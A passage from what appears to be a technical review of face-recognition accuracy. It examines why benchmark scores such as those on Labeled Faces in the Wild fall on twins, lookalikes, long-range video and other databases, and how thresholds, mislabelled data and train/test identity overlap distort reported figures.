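Algorithms have clearly improved on Cross-Age LFW since 2017, but they may not be able to improve much more, because all 15 algorithms scored between 95.97 and 96.18 percent. Scores this close suggest that they fail on many of the same pairs. Wrong labels could be one reason, since Zheng and colleagues checked the identities by hand but acknowledged that some might be incorrect. The best result on ND-Twins is less certain, because the next-best algorithm scored only 75.82 percent.

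Eclipse and ND-Twins were also harder than two earlier sets whose creators had added artificial face masks or lowered the image quality. Wu and colleagues checked whether the algorithms did badly on mugshots in general, since mugshots differ from the web photographs used to train them. All 15 algorithms scored above 99.7 percent on 6,000 random pairs from the same mugshot collection, so the low scores on Hadrian and Eclipse come from the choice of pairs.

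For Eclipse, the researchers used a face-recognition algorithm to find the hardest pairs among those with the right exposure. They also limited each photograph to six appearances in a set. Without that limit, accuracy was below 55 percent on Hadrian and Eclipse, and no algorithm beat chance on ND-Twins. Accuracy on pairs from one collection of mugshots could thus be above 99.7 percent, about 83 percent or below 55 percent, depending on how the researchers picked the pairs.

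The method of selection also complicates comparisons between groups. On Eclipse, the five algorithms trained on one of the collections scored between 92 and 97 percent for men but between 65 and 74 percent for women, and lowest for white women. Wu and colleagues kept the hardest 1,000 same-person pairs in each group, starting from 7,000 pairs of white women and 2,098 of Black women. A larger pool contains more extreme pairs, so pool size may explain part of the gap between white and Black women. It can't explain why men scored so much higher, because the pool for white men was larger than the pool for Black women.

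Other researchers have begun to use the new sets. *Restricted Receptive Fields for Face Verification* (2025), for example, includes Hadrian and Eclipse among its seven test sets.

### Lookalikes and twins

DoppelVer is a test set of lookalikes, with 27,693 images of 390 people. According to Wu and colleagues, existing algorithms score over 97 percent on it, so unrelated lookalikes are a much smaller problem for them than twins. Accuracy also depends on the training images. In *Vec2Face+ for Face Dataset Generation* (2025), algorithms trained on computer-generated faces scored between 62 and 93 percent on a version of DoppelVer and about 50 percent, which is chance, on a set of identical twins.

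A system that scores well on DoppelVer may still accept lookalikes in use, because DoppelVer's test procedure sets the threshold on lookalike pairs, while many evaluations set it on random pairs of people. *Reliable Detection of Doppelgängers based on Deep Face Representations* (2022) found that lookalikes received very high similarity scores from a commercial system and greatly increased its false match rate, and concluded that thresholds based on random pairs make a system seem more secure than it is. The paper also describes a second check for lookalikes, which examines how the two embeddings differ instead of reducing them to one score. Its error rate was below 2.7 percent at the setting where its two kinds of error were equally common. The embeddings therefore contained useful information that was missing from the similarity score.

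Identical twins remain difficult for current algorithms. *Revisiting Face Recognition for Monozygotic Twins* (Zang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2022 NIST evaluation that used a threshold at which one in 10,000 pairs of different people who are not twins is falsely matched. Most algorithms accepted one twin as the other 98 to 99 percent of the time, and the best did so 47.5 percent of the time. On a test with equal numbers of same-person and twin pairs, an algorithm that accepts 98 percent of the twin pairs can't be more than 51 percent accurate.

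Zang and colleagues built a test set of 21,120 pairs from web photographs of 80 sets of celebrity twins. They set the threshold on twin pairs, as Wu and colleagues had done for ND-Twins, and found that current algorithms can score just over 76 percent.

Some twin tests measure only one kind of error. *AHAN* (2026) describes an algorithm designed for twins and uses three tests. The test labeled hardest contains only pairs of different twins, so an algorithm that always answered "mismatch" would score 100 percent.

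People can tell twins apart better than chance, but the evidence on whether they beat algorithms is mixed. Zang and colleagues describe an experiment by Biswas and colleagues in which 25 people judged 100 pairs of frontal photographs with no time limit. They averaged 93 percent, with individual scores from 78 to 100 percent. Parde and colleagues found that a deep network was more accurate than nearly all of 87 students on pairs that included faces turned to the side. The 93 percent can't be compared directly with the algorithms' 76 percent because the photographs and test pairs were different.

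The people in Biswas and colleagues' experiment often relied on moles, scars and freckles, which they mentioned for more than 40 percent of the pairs they judged correctly and only 15 percent of those they got wrong. Of the 80 sets of celebrity twins, 43 have a skin mark that could distinguish them, but Zang and colleagues found that current algorithms do not use such marks. Brahmbhatt and colleagues' method, which compares the type and position of skin marks, reached 96 percent on 319 selected photographs from 74 sets of twins.

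## How far accuracy has fallen on new databases

When researchers test a face-matching algorithm on a new database, its score can drop by anywhere from a few percentage points to more than 70. Some of these drops are real losses of accuracy, but others come from comparing two different kinds of score, such as the share of pairs an algorithm judges correctly and the share of searches in which it ranks the right person first.

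### The search for 95 and 60

No single study seems to have reported an algorithm that is about 95 percent accurate on its benchmark and about 60 percent accurate on difficult pairs from another database. Several studies contain numbers close to these, but the reasons for them differ.

Estévez-Almenzar, Baeza-Yates and Castillo (2025), in *Human Response to Decision Support in Face Matching*, asked people to match faces with the help of software that was right 95 percent of the time. Volunteers first rated 540 pairs from a database called DemogPairs. The researchers put 30 of the pairs that people found most uncertain into a Hard Set, and 30 slightly less uncertain pairs into a Normal Set. People working without the software were right on 67 percent of the Normal Set and 57 percent of the Hard Set. The software's accuracy could not fall on the hard pairs because the researchers fixed it in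 advance. They took the scores of two combined networks and reversed as many answers as they needed to reach 95, 50 or 5 percent.

Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, also chose how accurate their labels would be. They showed students pairs of faces with an on-screen label such as "same" or "different", to stand in for the output of a passport gate. They made the labels right for 60 percent of the pairs, wrong for 20 percent and "unresolved" for the rest.

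News coverage of the MegaFace challenge, in which algorithms searched for a face among a million strangers, is another possible source of the claimed fall from 95 to 60 percent. IEEE Spectrum's *One Million Faces Challenge Even the Best Facial Recognition Algorithms* reported that some top algorithms fell from above 90 percent on small datasets to below 60 percent. The one-paragraph summary in Physics Today, *Large data sets overwhelm facial recognition software* (2016), also mentions success rates above 95 percent on small databases, and a reader could easily have combined the two figures.

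*An Evaluation of Forensic Facial Recognition* (Norman, Agarwal and Farid, 2023) describes a test modelled on a police lineup. The network receives a photograph of one person and has to pick out the same person from six mugshot-style portraits. The other five show the people whose embeddings are most similar to that person's, so they are the faces the network is most likely to confuse with the right one. An answer is correct if the right portrait gets the highest similarity score. Random guessing would succeed 16.7 percent of the time.

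Norman and colleagues tested FaceNet and a newer network, ArcFace, on CASIA-WebFace, a collection of web photographs of celebrities. FaceNet picked the right portrait 73.1 percent of the time and ArcFace 82.7 percent. Norman and colleagues contrast these results with the 95 to 99 percent that earlier papers had reported for the two networks. But FaceNet's 99.63 percent came from judging whether two photographs in Labeled Faces in the Wild showed the same person, which is a different and easier task, so the gap between that figure and 73.1 percent does not measure a fall in accuracy.

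The same study also used 200,000 computer-generated images of 8,000 invented people, which let the researchers change one condition at a time. On these images, FaceNet was right 94.9 percent of the time when the decoys were less similar to the person and 75.5 percent when they were the most similar. Its accuracy was 63.1 percent (65 percent in the abstract) when the person also wore dark glasses or a mask, had their head turned by more than 30 degrees and stood in low light. The 94.9 and 63.1 percent figures can be compared because they are for the same network and use the same kind of score.

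ArcFace's accuracy fell much less under the same three conditions, from 95.6 percent to 88.4 percent. The fall to 63 percent therefore applies to a 2015 network on a test the researchers deliberately made difficult.

A fall in accuracy from 95 to 60 percent fairly summarizes what researchers have measured on distant surveillance video when an algorithm has learned mainly from web photographs. It does not describe results on passport-style portraits, where good algorithms now make few errors.

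### Everyday photographs and identity checks

By 2013, face recognition was accurate on carefully taken photographs, with error rates as low as one in 1,000. In *The Challenge of Face Recognition From Digital Point-and-Shoot Cameras*, Phillips, Beveridge and colleagues (2013) tested face recognition on the kind of photos people take of their friends. Their set has 9,376 images of 293 people, balanced for distance to the camera, type of camera, location and whether the person faced the camera.

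Phillips and colleagues tested two publicly available algorithms and a high-quality commercial one. None of the three matched more than 21 percent of the same-person pairs at a false match rate of 0.1 percent, or more than 41 percent at 1 percent. The Ugly set of 2011 had given a similarly low 15 percent, but its creators had filled it with pairs that algorithms scored badly. Phillips and colleagues instead balanced their set by how the photographs were taken, so their low rate is better evidence of how algorithms of the time handled everyday pictures. The usual measures of image quality did not explain why the pictures were so hard to match.

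Deep networks soon brought scores on Labeled Faces in the Wild above 99 percent. Zhou, Cao and Yin (2015), at the Chinese company Megvii, reported one of the highest, 99.50 percent, in *Naive-Deep Face Recognition*. They then tested the same system on photographs of Chinese people, collected to imitate a real identity check. At a false match rate of one in 100,000, the system matched only 66 percent of the same-person pairs.

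The two figures also measure different things, since the 99.50 percent is the share of all pairs judged correctly, while the 66 percent is the share of same-person pairs that the system matched at a much stricter threshold. The new photographs were probably harder too, because many showed a person at different ages and the system had learned from web photographs of celebrities, in which age varies little.

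Zhou and colleagues also gave people the pairs that the system had failed on, and people got 90 percent of them right. This result overstates the human advantage, because the researchers used only pairs the system had gotten wrong and averaged ten people's answers. Noyes and Hill warn that averaging several people's answers produces a higher score than a typical person would get alone.

### A million strangers

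In *The MegaFace Benchmark*, Kemelmacher-Shlizerman, Seitz and colleagues (2015) measured how accuracy changes when only the size of the search grows. They collected a million photographs of more than 690,000 people from the photo-sharing site Flickr to use as "distractors", faces of strangers among which an algorithm had to find the right person.

The people to be found came from two other collections, one with 50 photographs of each of 80 celebrities and the other with 975 photographs of 82 people at different ages. For each search, the researchers placed one photograph of a person among the distractors and searched with another photograph of that person. The score, called rank-1 accuracy, was the share of searches in which the right photograph came first. The celebrity photographs allow 2,450 possible searches for each celebrity and 196,000 for all 80.

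With ten distractors, which the researchers considered about as hard as Labeled Faces in the Wild, the top algorithms scored above 95 percent. With a million, algorithms that had scored above 95 percent on Labeled Faces in the Wild ranked the right person first in 35 to 75 percent of searches. Two simple methods included for comparison fell below 10 percent. The people, algorithms and scoring were the same at both sizes, so differences in them can't explain the fall within this test.

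*How well do facial recognition algorithms cope with a million strangers?* (Langston, 2016) reports that some algorithms with accuracy above 95 percent at a small scale fell as low as 33 percent in a larger, two-part test. Google's FaceNet was the most accurate on one part, at 75 percent, and an algorithm from the Russian company N-TechLab was the most accurate on the other, at 73 percent.

These figures correspond to very few errors per comparison, though they look poor. If all searches were equally hard and all comparisons independent, an algorithm that finds the right person first in 75 percent of searches would rank a stranger above the right photograph about once in 3.5 million comparisons. An algorithm at 35 percent would make this error about once in a million comparisons. Labeled Faces in the Wild is far too small to show a difference between these two error rates.

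More training photographs generally helped, but not in proportion to their number. N-TechLab's larger network compared favourably with FaceNet on the celebrity photographs, although it was trained on about 18 million photographs and FaceNet on more than 500 million. Larger age gaps between photographs and differences in head position made recognition harder, and the effect of head position grew with the number of distractors. Children were harder to recognise than adults, possibly because the training collections contained fewer photographs of them.

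### Wrong labels in MegaFace

Part of the fall came from mistakes in the data. The MegaFace team gathered its photographs automatically, assuming that different faces in one picture, and pictures from different Flickr users, usually show different people. They accepted that a few people might appear more than once, since the distractors only had to be varied. Wrong names on photographs of the people being searched for were a bigger problem, because they made some searches impossible to get right.

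ArcFace's developers later corrected the test data by hand. This raised their network's rank-1 accuracy on the celebrity photographs from about 81 percent to about 98 percent in a search among a million distractors, with no change to the network.

A small share of wrong names can lower accuracy this much because every search uses two photographs of the same person, and both need the right name. If 5 percent of the photographs have the wrong name, nearly 10 percent of the searches (1 − 0.95²) will fail even with a perfect algorithm. For wrong names alone to explain the whole difference between 81 and 98 percent, about 9 percent of the photographs would have to be mislabeled.

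The correction also changes how the first MegaFace results should be read. A network that scored 98 percent on the corrected data scored only 81 percent on the uncorrected data, so the highest possible score there was probably about 83 percent. With correct labels, N-TechLab's 73 percent would be roughly 88 percent, assuming the labeling errors affected both algorithms equally. The same adjustment would raise a score of 35 percent to only about 42 percent, so the weaker algorithms' accuracy really did fall a long way.

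Training data also contained wrong labels. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *The Devil of Face Recognition is in the Noise*, studied these errors in MegaFace and in MS-Celeb-1M, another large collection of faces. They released cleaned subsets of both and found that a network trained on the original collections needs orders of magnitude more photographs to match the accuracy of one trained on a clean subset.

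The best algorithms' accuracy had fallen to 60 percent when they searched among a million strangers, but by 2018 they did much better. Noyes and Hill describe tests by Ranjan and colleagues on collections of more than a million uncontrolled photographs. The top algorithm ranked the right person first more than 95 percent of the time in five of six tests, and 90.8 percent of the time in the other. In verification at a false match rate of 0.1 percent, it was more than 94 percent accurate on three difficult sets of web photographs.

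Scores on difficult pairs were also rising. Noyes and Hill describe a test on 20 such pairs of frontal photographs, in which an algorithm from 2015 did about as well as the median student and one from 2017 did about as well as the median forensic examiner.

*Deep Face Recognition* (2018), a survey of the field, gives a typical score of 77.9 percent on Cross-Pose LFW, more than 20 points below what good algorithms were scoring on the original Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW). Six years later, the 15 algorithms that Wu and colleagues tested averaged 94.0 percent on Cross-Pose LFW, about six points below their average on the original, so the gap had shrunk by more than two thirds. The comparison is fair because both tests measure the share of pairs judged correctly.

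The survey also gives one algorithm's results on two sets drawn from MS-Celeb-1M, one random and one hard. The algorithm could name the person in 87.5 percent of the random photographs and 79.1 percent of the hard ones while keeping 95 percent of its answers correct. This fall of about eight points is much smaller than the falls that made the news in 2016.

### Portraits, webcams and video

In an early evaluation before MegaFace, NIST found that the best algorithm put the right person first about 92 percent of the time when searching police portraits from 1.6 million criminal records. Accuracy fell by the same number of percentage points with each tenfold increase in the collection's size. The best algorithms in MegaFace did worse in a smaller collection, so collection size can't be the main reason for their low scores. Uncontrolled photographs and wrong labels also mattered.

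Algorithms have since become much better at searching portraits. In the April 2023 test on 1.6 million mugshots, many were more than 99 percent accurate. That test was also stricter, because it limited false matches, while the early one counted only how often the right person ranked first.

These high scores are for portraits. Canmetin and colleagues point out that 14 percent of the images in NIST's evaluation now come from webcams at service desks in the United States, but they argue that even these don't reflect the complexity of photographs taken in real use.

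In a separate study of faces in video, NIST limited the collections to 48,000 people because the lower quality of the faces reduces accuracy, according to Lab Manager's *Identifying Faces in Video Images is Major Challenge, Report Shows*. The mugshot collection was about 30 times as large.

An older algorithm can lose accuracy from one database to another even when both contain good portraits. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, ran a freely available version of FaceNet on 200 pairs of male faces, half from a Glasgow database of white faces and half from a database of Arab faces. All the photographs were frontal, with neutral expressions and the background removed, and the software used the same threshold for every pair.

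FaceNet made 3 errors on the Glasgow pairs (about 97 percent correct) and 11 on the Arab pairs (about 89 percent correct). Seven of the 11 were missed matches and four were false matches. The score, the threshold and the style of photograph were the same, which makes this one of the cleanest comparisons between databases, but it is small enough that a few errors more or fewer would change the gap noticeably. Kokje and colleagues also left out two further pairs that the software failed to process.

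### General-purpose vision models

Researchers have recently begun to use general-purpose vision models for face recognition. These models learn from broad collections of images, often with captions, and are not trained specifically to tell faces apart. Rubab, Tong and Ross (2026), in *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks*, compared ten of them with four networks built for faces, including ArcFace.

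One study tested whether different networks represent faces in similar ways. When the researchers used an embedding from the face network ArcFace to search a collection of embeddings from another, AdaFace, the right person came first in fewer than 1 percent of searches. They then calculated a simple linear transformation, such as a rotation, to convert one network's embeddings into the other's. With it, the right person came first in 98.5 percent of searches on a set of frontal celebrity photographs and 99.6 percent on Labeled Faces in the Wild. In both cases, they calculated the transformation from embeddings of other people in the same database.

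The researchers also calculated the transformation on the celebrity photographs and applied it to Labeled Faces in the Wild. Pairs of face-specific networks averaged 95.2 percent, while pairs of general-purpose models scored about 50 to 65 percent.

The figures of 95 and 60 here come from two groups of models on the same database, so they do not show one system getting worse. They also measure how well two models' embeddings match after a transformation, which is harder than searching with a single model. Even so, general-purpose models seem to lose more accuracy when the database changes. For CLIP and ALIGN, two such models, the right person came first in 87.2 percent of searches on Labeled Faces in the Wild when Rubab and colleagues calculated the transformation from other people in that database.

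### Long-range video

The largest fall in accuracy for a widely used network is on video filmed at long range. In *TransFIRA+*, Tu, Narayan and colleagues (2026) tested two networks on two image sets. IJB-C contains varied photographs and video frames, taken from the web, of 3,531 people. BRIAR, which is not public, contains long-range surveillance video, often of very poor quality, of 615 people. In both tests, the software combines several images of a person into one embedding before making a comparison.

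The first network was a version of ArcFace trained on web photographs. The second was trained on BRIAR video with a method called CosFace. The table gives the share of same-person comparisons that each network matched.

| False match rate | ArcFace on IJB-C | ArcFace on BRIAR | CosFace on BRIAR | CosFace on IJB-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in 1,000 | 97.3% | 42.7% | 90.8% | 96.8% |
| One in 10,000 | 95.6% | 19.2% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
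| One in a million | 78.8% | 8.5% | 75.0% | 24.4% |

At a false match rate of one in 10,000, the share of comparisons ArcFace matched was 76 percentage points lower on BRIAR than on IJB-C. The network trained on BRIAR matched 84.2 percent of the same BRIAR comparisons, so it is possible to match faces in the video.

The BRIAR-trained network did better on the web images than on BRIAR at the two looser settings, but at the strictest, one in a million, it fell from 75.0 percent on BRIAR to 24.4 percent on IJB-C. A buyer comparing the two networks would choose ArcFace if they tested only on web images and the BRIAR-trained network if they tested only on BRIAR.

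Many of ArcFace's errors on BRIAR came from including useless video frames. Tu and colleagues trained a second network to predict, for each frame, whether its embedding would be closer to the right person than to anybody else. They removed the frames that failed this test and combined the rest. Without any change to ArcFace itself, the share of comparisons it matched rose from 19.2 to 75.1 percent at a false match rate of one in 10,000. The second network had learned from BRIAR video of other people, so this improvement also depended on having examples of the new kind of image.

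The gain from filtering is probably slightly overstated. The rates for ArcFace without filtering are all multiples of 1/260, which suggests that the test had 260 same-person comparisons. The rates with filtering fit 249 comparisons, so 11 seem to have dropped out, presumably because no usable frames were left. Counting those 11 as misses would lower the rate with filtering to about 72 percent.

People in security camera video remain hard to identify even when software uses more than the face. Tu and colleagues combined face and body recognition on two sets of video and measured how often the first result from another camera showed the right person. Their best method succeeded in 79.7 percent of searches on the first set, which came from indoor and courtyard cameras, and 60.8 percent on the second, which came from cameras covering roads, parking areas, entrances and stairwells. Half the faces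 in the second set were no more than about 16 pixels high, compared with 33 in the first. The second set had only 66 people in its test, so its low score was not due to a large collection.

### When accuracy still falls to about 60 percent

The table gives the verification results as accuracy on a test with equal numbers of same-person and different-person pairs, which makes them easier to compare with the figures 95 and 60. It lists them in chronological order and omits searches because rank-1 accuracy can't be converted to this measure.

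| Algorithm | First images | Second images | False match rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best result in the point-and-shoot test, 2013 | Up to 99.9% (controlled photographs) | 60% (point-and-shoot photographs) | One in 1,000 for the second figure |
| Megvii, 2015 | 99.5% (Labeled Faces in the Wild) | 83% (Chinese identity check) | One in 100,000 for the second figure |
| FaceNet, 2026 test | 97% (Glasgow portraits) | 89% (Arab portraits) | One fixed threshold |
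| ArcFace, 2026 test | 98% (IJB-C) | 60% (BRIAR) | One in 10,000 |
| CosFace trained on BRIAR, 2026 test | 92% (BRIAR) | 96% (IJB-C) | One in 10,000 |
| CosFace trained on BRIAR, 2026 test | 87% (BRIAR) | 62% (IJB-C) | One in a million |

The first figure in the 2013 row comes from the general error rate for controlled photographs and may belong to a different algorithm. The Megvii row compares a result at the most favourable threshold with one at a strict threshold, so part of the drop in accuracy comes from the change in threshold.

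ArcFace's results in 2026 come closest to the original pair, at 98 and 60 percent. At the setting used for the 60 percent figure, ArcFace gets almost every different-person comparison right but misses about four in five of the same-person ones. With a threshold that allows one false match in 1,000, its accuracy on BRIAR would be about 71 percent, and a looser threshold might raise it further.

The evidence no longer supports a fall to 60 percent for clear portraits of cooperative people, even in searches of more than a million faces. The best algorithms also handle most web photographs well, including those with large differences in age or head position. Accuracy can still be near 60 percent, or lower, on identical twins and on pairs that researchers chose because algorithms fail on them. It is also near 60 percent on distant or low-quality video when the algorithm was trained on web photographs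 and must meet a strict limit on false matches. The network trained on BRIAR was 92 percent accurate on such video under the same limit.

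## Why scores and thresholds do not carry over

Accuracy falls on a new database because the similarity scores change. The usual cause is distribution shift, a difference between the images developers used to train or test a system and those it now processes. Distribution shift can reduce accuracy in two ways, and adjusting the threshold corrects only one of them.

### Two bell curves

When a tester scores thousands of same-person pairs and plots how often each score occurs, the plot usually resembles a bell curve, with most scores near the average. Different-person pairs produce another bell curve around a lower average. The threshold falls within both curves, so same-person pairs that score below it are missed and different-person pairs that score above it are falsely matched.

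The table shows one algorithm, with a threshold of 0.40, on three imaginary databases that each have equal numbers of both kinds of pair. Every curve has a standard deviation of 0.10, so about two thirds of its scores lie within 0.10 of its average.

| Database | Average score, same person | Average score, different people | Misses | False matches | Accuracy at 0.40 | Accuracy at the best threshold |
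|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.565 | 0.235 | 5% | 5% | 95% | 95% (at 0.40) |
| B | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.05% | 50% | 75% | 95% (at 0.565) |
| C | 0.40 | 0.35 | 50% | 31% | 60% | 60% (at 0.375) |

On database B, every score is 0.165 higher than on A. The algorithm still tells people apart as well as before, because the same-person and different-person averages are still 0.33 apart. But the threshold of 0.40 now falls in the middle of the different-person curve, so half of those pairs count as matches and accuracy drops to 75 percent. Raising the threshold by 0.165 restores the 95 percent accuracy. If every score were instead 0.165 lower than on A, accuracy would also be 75 percent, but nearly all the errors would be misses.

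On database C, the averages are only 0.05 apart and the curves almost coincide. Even the best threshold raises accuracy only from 59.6 to 59.9 percent. Because the scores barely separate same-person pairs from different-person pairs, only a better algorithm or better photographs can improve accuracy much.

When both curves have the same spread, the best possible accuracy depends only on the gap between the averages:

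best accuracy = Φ(gap ÷ (2 × standard deviation))

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A gap of half a standard deviation gives 60 percent accuracy, a gap of 3.3 standard deviations gives 95 percent, and a gap of about 4.7 gives 99 percent.

Published comparisons tend to show only lost separation. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) noted in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* that most academic studies report misses at a fixed false match rate, which means choosing a new threshold for each set of images. The vast majority of deployed systems use one threshold for all images. ArcFace's fall from 95.6 to 19.2 percent on long-range video is lost separation, because the testers fixed the false match rate in both tests. In the field, a misplaced threshold could have caused further errors.

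FaceNet's results on Glasgow and Arab portraits, which used the same threshold, also suggest some loss of separation between the two score curves. If both curves had only shifted together, one kind of error would have risen and the other fallen, but FaceNet made more errors of both kinds on the Arab portraits than on the Glasgow ones. The numbers were small, however.

### Cameras and capture conditions

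Two photographs of the same person score higher when taken in similar conditions. In *Contamination at the Operating Point*, Dai, Taha and colleagues (2026) tested an ArcFace network on web photographs of 150,000 people, four of each. At a false match rate of one in a million, the network missed 18.5 percent of same-person pairs when they drew the four photographs at random from each person's folder, and 0.85 percent when they took the first four.

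The first photographs in a folder were more alike than photographs drawn at random, perhaps because many came from the same event. Their average same-person score was 0.77, against 0.60 for the random ones. The threshold needed for one false match in a million barely changed, from 0.456 to 0.465, so the 22-fold difference in misses came almost entirely from the lower same-person scores of the random photographs.

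Capture conditions can also make a threshold too high or too low. In *On the Use of Synthetic Data for Threshold Calibration in Face Recognition*, Apila (2026) asked whether border agencies could choose thresholds using computer-generated faces. This matters because EU rules set accuracy limits for the Entry/Exit System but do not tell member states how to choose the threshold for their own checks, and privacy law limits their use of real photographs.

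Apila tested EdgeFace, a small network that scores 99.80 percent on Labeled Faces in the Wild, on two collections of computer-generated faces. A false match rate of 0.1 percent required a threshold of 0.492 on the first collection and 0.640 on the second. When Apila applied the first threshold to the second collection, the false match rate was 2.39 percent, 24 times the target, and the network missed only 0.07 percent of same-person pairs.

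On real photographs, the 0.640 threshold was too strict. Pairs of different people averaged a score of 0.015 on both of Apila's real collections, much lower than on the computer-generated ones. Same-person pairs averaged 0.876 in controlled portraits, where the network missed 0.3 percent of them, and 0.692 in varied photographs of celebrities, where it missed 28.5 percent. False matches among the celebrities were at least 500 times rarer than the target rate, so a looser threshold would have matched many of the missed pairs.

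The choice of threshold also affected security. Apila tested morphs, single images blended from two faces, which can let two people share a passport. The network accepted 73 percent of the morphs as the person they resembled less at the 0.492 threshold, and 14 percent at 0.640.

Very poor images can raise the similarity scores between different people. Grother's slides *Face Recognition* (2026) include a picture of 32 by 24 pixels that scored high against a photograph of somebody else. His plots also show that false matches and missed matches both become more common as the face turns away. A threshold can therefore be too loose for tiny images, while turned heads make it harder to separate scores for the same person from scores for different people.

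Even a leading system can miss many more matches when capture conditions change. According to the Federation of American Scientists' 2026 policy report, *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, the system that performed best on mugshots missed about one match in 500 on those images, but about one in 30 when it compared kiosk pictures with visa photographs.

### Posed photographs and fixed cameras

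Balaban (2015), in *Deep learning and face recognition*, noted that professional photographers took almost all the pictures in Labeled Faces in the Wild with good cameras in good light. He warned that networks trained on such pictures would probably do badly on less controlled ones, such as ordinary phone photos.

A fixed camera has no photographer to wait for the right moment. Canmetin and colleagues list conditions that make recognition harder for such cameras, including sunglasses, masks, weather, movement and crowds. They also cite an independent review that could confirm only eight of 42 matches in live trials by London's Metropolitan Police. The share of alerts that are correct depends heavily on how many wanted people walk past, so this figure does not measure how far the score curves moved.

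On the long-range video described earlier, a network trained on such video matched over four times as many same-person comparisons as ArcFace, which was trained on web photographs. The shift from posed photographs to fixed cameras mainly reduces the separation between same-person and different-person scores, and training on the new kind of image can restore much of it.

### People who appear in both training and test data

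Developers and testers often collect photographs of the same celebrities from the web, so a network may be tested on people who were in its training data. The rules for Labeled Faces in the Wild forbid this, but in *Identity Overlap Between Face Recognition Train/Test Data*, Wu, Tian and colleagues (2024) found many of the benchmark's people in MS1MV2, a widely used training dataset.

To measure the effect, Dai and colleagues applied six training methods to each of three equal-sized subsets of MS1MV2, one with none of the people who also appear in the tests and two with some of them. They reported that the overlap raised accuracy by 0.04 to 1.01 percentage points, and by 0.44 on average, across Labeled Faces in the Wild and four related tests. The gain was larger on the harder tests.

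Dai and colleagues found a much larger effect at strict thresholds. They used a network trained on WebFace42M, a collection of 42 million photographs of about 2 million people, and tested it on MS1MV3, which has 93,431 people. To find the overlap, they used a separate network to search the training data for each test person. The search was set to wrongly flag only one in 1,000 people who were not there, and it flagged 88.6 percent of the test people.

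They then removed the flagged people and some duplicates from the test, leaving 10,102 people and the same network.

| False match rate | Misses, all test people | Misses, overlapping people removed |
|---|---|---|
| One in 10,000 | 0.46% | 1.65% |
| One in 100,000 | 0.71% | 4.49% |
| One in a million | 1.38% | 19.14% |

Removing the same number of people at random made no difference, so the size of the test does not explain the result.

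Overlap produces both failures. At the old threshold for one false match in a million, 0.339, the network missed 4.72 percent of the new people's same-person pairs, 3.4 times the original rate, because these pairs had lower scores and so separation was lost. Keeping the false match rate at one in a million required raising the threshold to 0.527, which increased the misses another fourfold, to 19.14 percent.

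The threshold had to rise because training pushes apart the faces of the people in the training set. The effect appears only in the most similar pairs. Scores for pairs of different people were almost identical for familiar and new people up to the 99.9th percentile, where they were 0.149 and 0.150. But one pair in a million scored above 0.31 among familiar people and above 0.53 among new ones. Bell curves fitted to the bulk of the scores would not show this difference.

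A buyer who kept the threshold of 0.339 would expect one false match in a million. Dai and colleagues' thresholds imply that the true rate for new people is between one in a million and one in 10,000.

The 19 percent figure may overstate the effect of familiarity. The people left in the test might be harder to recognise for other reasons, such as worse photographs or wrong labels, and a random removal can't rule this out. The estimate also has a wide margin of error, from 15.8 to 23.8 percent.

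Overlap also distorts comparisons between systems. A public network missed 3.2 times as many pairs as Dai and colleagues' own network before the overlap was removed, but only 1.5 times as many afterwards.

Some developers try to remove people who appear in the tests from their training data, with uneven results. The WebFace42M team reported removing overlap with several tests, including IJB-C, but Dai and colleagues still flagged 14.3 percent of the people in IJB-C as present in the training data. One person checked 100 of the flagged cases by eye, could judge 58 and confirmed 40, which suggests a true overlap of about 10 percent. The share flagged depended heavily on where the test photographs came from. It was 60 and 49 percent in two tests of masked faces built from Chinese celebrity lists, but at most 0.3 percent in three tests whose creators photographed volunteers or otherwise collected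 their own images.

### A test that is nearly solved

Balaban already considered Labeled Faces in the Wild saturated in 2015. DeepID3, trained on 290,000 photographs, had scored 99.53 percent, and FaceNet, trained on 200 million, had scored 99.63. The 0.1-point difference was about the size of each score's standard error, so the test could not show whether training on hundreds of times more photographs had helped.

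The 6,000-pair test still separates systems poorly. Apila lists networks with between 1 million and more than 100 million adjustable parameters, and their scores run from 99.28 to 99.83 percent. The large ArcFace network beats the small EdgeFace by 0.03 percentage points, or two pairs.

Dai and colleagues note that six training methods differed by only 0.17 points on average across the wider family of related tests. That is less than the 0.44 points a network can gain when people in the test also appear in its training data, so a ranking on these tests may reflect this overlap.

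Saturation, when accuracy on a test is close to perfect, hides both failures but does not cause them. Nearly all same-person and different-person scores in such a test are far from the threshold, so two systems can have almost the same accuracy even if one system's same-person and different-person scores would start to overlap much sooner on harder photographs.

Harder benchmarks can have too few people to set a threshold precisely. IJB-C has 15.6 million different-person comparisons, but many share a face because they involve only 3,531 people. Dai and colleagues estimate that, at a false match rate of one in a million, these comparisons are equivalent to about 2.7 million independent ones. The threshold is then based on only two or three independent false matches, fewer than the minimum of 10 or 30 in common rules of thumb. A threshold this imprecise may not suit even another sample of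 similar photographs.

### Years of tuning to one test

Researchers have used the same public pairs for almost two decades, and choosing the version of an algorithm that scores best on them inflates the published figure. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions, each truly 99.5 percent accurate on pairs like those in Labeled Faces in the Wild. On 6,000 pairs, luck alone gives the scores a standard deviation of about 0.09 percentage points. If the versions' errors were independent, the best would score about 99.67 percent. In practice, the versions would fail on many of the same pairs, so the inflation would be smaller.

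This kind of tuning can reorder the top algorithms on a saturated test, but it can't explain falls of tens of percentage points. Slower tuning across the whole field might do more harm. If researchers keep the training methods and photographs that raise scores on web pictures of celebrities, their algorithms may separate faces poorly in other pictures. Direct evidence for this is scarce, and the effect is hard to distinguish from the effect of the pictures themselves.

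According to the Federation of American Scientists, developers are especially unlikely to fit their algorithms to NIST's test images because the images are hidden. Developers can still concentrate on the measure that decides their rank. The 2019 NIST study observed that their main incentive was to reduce misses across everyone tested. They gained little by making false matches equally rare in every group.

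### Who is in the database

NIST tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The false match rate often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while the false non-match rate usually differed by a factor of less than three.

In good-quality application photographs, false matches were most common among West African, East African and East Asian people and least common among Eastern Europeans. Women had two to five times as many false matches as men, and rates were also higher among children and the elderly. Some algorithms developed in China had low rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that training data contributes to these differences.

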